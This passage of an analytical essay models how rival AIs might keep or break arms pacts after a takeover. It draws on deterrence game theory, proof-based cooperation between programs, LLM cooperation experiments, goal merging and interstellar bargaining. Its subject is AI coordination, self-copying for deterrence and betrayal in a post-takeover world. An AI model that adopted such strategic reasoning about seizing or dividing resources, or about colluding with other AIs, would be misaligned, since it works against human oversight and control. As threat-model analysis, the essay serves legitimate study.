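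Slow detection makes the pact harder to keep. If an AI can arm secretly for ten rounds, it collects 4 units in each round before the other retaliates, and δ must be at least about 0.9 to deter it. In general, a delay of k rounds requires δᵏ to be at least one third. With yearly rounds, an AI that values next year's payoff at 0.99 of this year's could just about keep a pact with a partner whose preparations took a century to discover.

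All this assumes that the victim survives to retaliate. Suppose instead that one betrayal destroys it. The winner then has nobody to arm against and gets 3 units in every later round, so betrayal is worth:

4 + 3δ / (1 − δ) = 1 + 3 / (1 − δ)

That is 1 unit more than restraint yields, however patient the AI is. If the winner also takes over the victim's resources and gets 6 units a round, even a perfectly patient AI would betray its partner given more than a 40 per cent chance of destroying it.

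An arms pact between rival AIs is much more stable if neither side can win by a surprise attack. An AI that likes composing music could hide copies of itself in many places. Those copies would preserve its taste for music even if they were unarmed, but they would deter an attack only if they could strike back.

### Reading each other's code

AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs to see whether a rival will keep a promise, which humans can't do with each other. A pact could then hold even if the AIs dealt with each other only once and there was no threat of retaliation.

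The simplest method is a program that shows restraint only if its opponent is an exact copy of itself. Two copies will both show restraint, and neither can gain by switching to another program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding one irrelevant comment to the code would break the arrangement. Simulating the opponent doesn't work well either, because the opponent may be simulating the simulator, and so on without end.

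Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid both problems with a program they call FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, which here means restrain, and cooperates only if it finds one. It isn't obvious that two FairBots would ever find such proofs, since each is waiting for the other. Let A mean that the first cooperates and B that the second does, and let □ mean "there is a proof that". If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So the logical system they use can prove:

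□(A and B) → (A and B)

By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, it can prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove that A and B are both true. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as the logical system it relies on proves only true statements. Two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and still cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prefer a variant, PrudentBot, which also takes advantage of programs that cooperate with everyone. An AI composer that refused on principle ever to arm itself would be safe with FairBot, but PrudentBot would arm against it.

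Barasz and colleagues do not yet conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single round. They assume that each program receives the other's true code, and the search for a proof might take impossibly long. They also leave open what happens when agents must choose among several good outcomes, or when three agents must divide a prize, so the composer and its rivals could all want a treaty and still disagree about how much each may keep.

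Early attempts to put the idea into practice went badly. In a 2013 tournament described in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), programs received each other's code, but analysing it was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. Language models are better at reading such code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time. That would be useful where mistakes do little harm, but if even 5 per cent of the partners an AI trusted betrayed it, and each betrayal was fatal, it would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten pacts.

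The programs in these tests are also far simpler than a mind, and nobody can yet tell from a language model's inner workings whether it will keep a promise. The composer and its rival could avoid this problem, without revealing their thoughts, by putting their weapons under the control of a short program that both could check. They would also need inspectors and sensors, because checking the program wouldn't show whether either side had a second arsenal.

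Code inspection could also hurt AIs that compose music. Barasz and colleagues note that an agent can reward or punish others for any feature of their code, so a rival could refuse to deal with AIs that compose. But composers could also give each other better terms than they give anyone else.

### Games between language models

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can keep agreements. Tewolde and colleagues had six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by not cooperating when the others do. They told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

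The study compared several arrangements that could give models a reason to cooperate. Models could meet the same partner repeatedly, or change partners and see a record of each new partner's past behaviour. They could also let a mediator act for them according to a published plan, or sign contracts that made one player pay another for particular moves. The models proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, where 0 per cent means everyone defects and 100 per cent means everyone cooperates.

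| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Same partner repeatedly | 59% | 99% |
| Changing partners, with records | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In the simulated selection, models that scored more points became more common over 1,000 steps. This eliminated the more cooperative models, such as the older GPT-4o, when there was no arrangement to support cooperation. Cooperation became more common when the models had a mediator, contracts or a regular partner, because models that defected or played badly became rarer. An agreement can therefore survive selection if keeping it earns points.

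Selection would still remove a taste for music that used up points. None of the models had anything to spend points on, so the experiment couldn't show this.

Reputation worked poorly, although in theory it can sustain cooperation as well as the other arrangements can. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. If many AIs seldom met the same partner twice, they might have similar trouble cooperating. These models were from 2024 and 2025, though, and later ones may do better.

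Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested cooperation between programs that could read an opponent's code. Copies of one language model, Kimi K2, wrote the programs. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, simulated selection could settle on either the honest type or the deceptive one. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain score maximisers displaced both. Like tastes, the instructions to be honest or deceptive shaped what a program would do. Whether those instructions survived depended on the game.

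*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. It found that contracts the agents negotiated themselves could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading.

All these results are weak evidence about how AIs would behave after a takeover. The experimenters enforced the contracts, no player could destroy another and keep its resources, and no player could hide an arsenal. The players' goals also came from their instructions, so the experiments didn't test whether a model would give up something it valued for its own sake.

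### Binding themselves, or merging

Without an experimenter to enforce their contracts, AIs would have to make themselves unable to break them. This matters most when one betrayal is fatal, because the threat of retaliation then deters nobody. An AI that composes music would also have to know that its rival is bound before disarming. The two could disarm in small steps, each dismantling 1 per cent of its original arsenal and checking that the other had done the same, so that a cheat would never be more than 1 per cent of that arsenal ahead. The last steps would be the most dangerous, because a few hidden missiles matter more when the other side has almost none.

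AIs could remove the need for promises by merging. A commenter on Millidge's talk imagined a merger between a mind that wants paperclips and one that wants staples, with weights of 99 and 1 per cent, and suggests that both could be better off. But if the composer were the weaker mind, its 1 per cent weight might get it a hundredth of the resources or nothing.

Other results are possible too, depending on how quickly extra music and extra paperclips lose their value. Suppose the merged mind divides its resources between music, M, and paperclips, P, to maximise:

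0.01 × √M + 0.99 × √P

It does best when M/P is (1/99)², so music gets about 0.01 per cent of the resources. If doubling the amount of a product instead halves the gap between its value and a maximum, the best ratio is √(1/99), and music gets about 9 per cent. The same 1 per cent weight can therefore lead to very different amounts of music.

A composer that could do this calculation would refuse a merger that left it with nothing, unless it expected to lose everything anyway. Even a guaranteed share of resources would shrink if the merged mind later merged with others on the same terms. After three such mergers, music's share would be one millionth of the total. But one millionth of the Sun's output is about 20 million times the energy humanity uses now, which could still support a great deal of music.

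If the composer wants minds that love composing to survive, as well as music, it has to get both written into the new mind's goals.

Millidge also imagines minds that merge for a while and separate again, like slime moulds, whose cells come together to reproduce and then disperse. The composer might merge with others for protection during a war and take its share back afterwards. But the merged mind would still have to be willing to split up, even if most of it wanted something else by then.

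### Bargaining with an agent that wants only growth

Carlsmith compares cooperating with a growth-only agent to cooperating with a leopard, or with a program that always defects. He is right that the composer can't offer such an agent a slower race as a benefit, but the agent could still have reasons to accept other bargains.

Suppose the composer and a growth-only agent own 50 stars each. A war would wreck 40 of the 100 stars, and the winner would take the other 60. With even odds, each would get an average of 30 stars from fighting, so both do better by keeping what they have. The growth-only agent should attack only if its chance of winning is above 83 per cent, because 83 per cent of 60 is about 50. If a war would wreck more than half the stars, the growth-only agent should prefer peace even if it were certain to win.

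These calculations assume that the AI wants the stars for itself. If it enjoys war or only wants resources burned, it would lose nothing if the stars were wrecked.

A growth-only agent and a composer could also trade. The growth-only agent doesn't care which stars it consumes, so it should be willing to give up the star that has the composer's favourite concert hall in return for two others.

Rival AIs might even agree on how to divide unclaimed space. In the earlier contest for a second galaxy, the growth-only agent burned its whole half of the first galaxy and won 71 per cent of the second. The composer burned about a fifth of a galaxy to win the other 29 per cent. Suppose the composer instead offers the growth-only agent 75 per cent of the second galaxy without a contest. The growth-only agent gets more than it would have won, and it can still burn its half of the first galaxy however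 it likes. The composer no longer has to burn anything to compete, so it keeps its half of the first galaxy and ends up with 0.75 of a galaxy in total instead of 0.59.

In that bargain, the growth-only agent accepts a larger share, and only the composer stops racing. If the growth-only agent then broke the bargain and raced for the rest, the composer would be too late to catch up, so the composer would need a way to enforce it.

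Peace would also become harder to keep as the growth-only agent grew stronger. Once it had a 90 per cent chance of winning a war over the 100 stars, it could expect to get 54 stars by fighting. The composer could keep the peace by handing over 5 of its stars, which would leave it with 45 instead of the 6 it could expect from a war. But the extra stars would make its rival stronger still, and the rival could then demand more.
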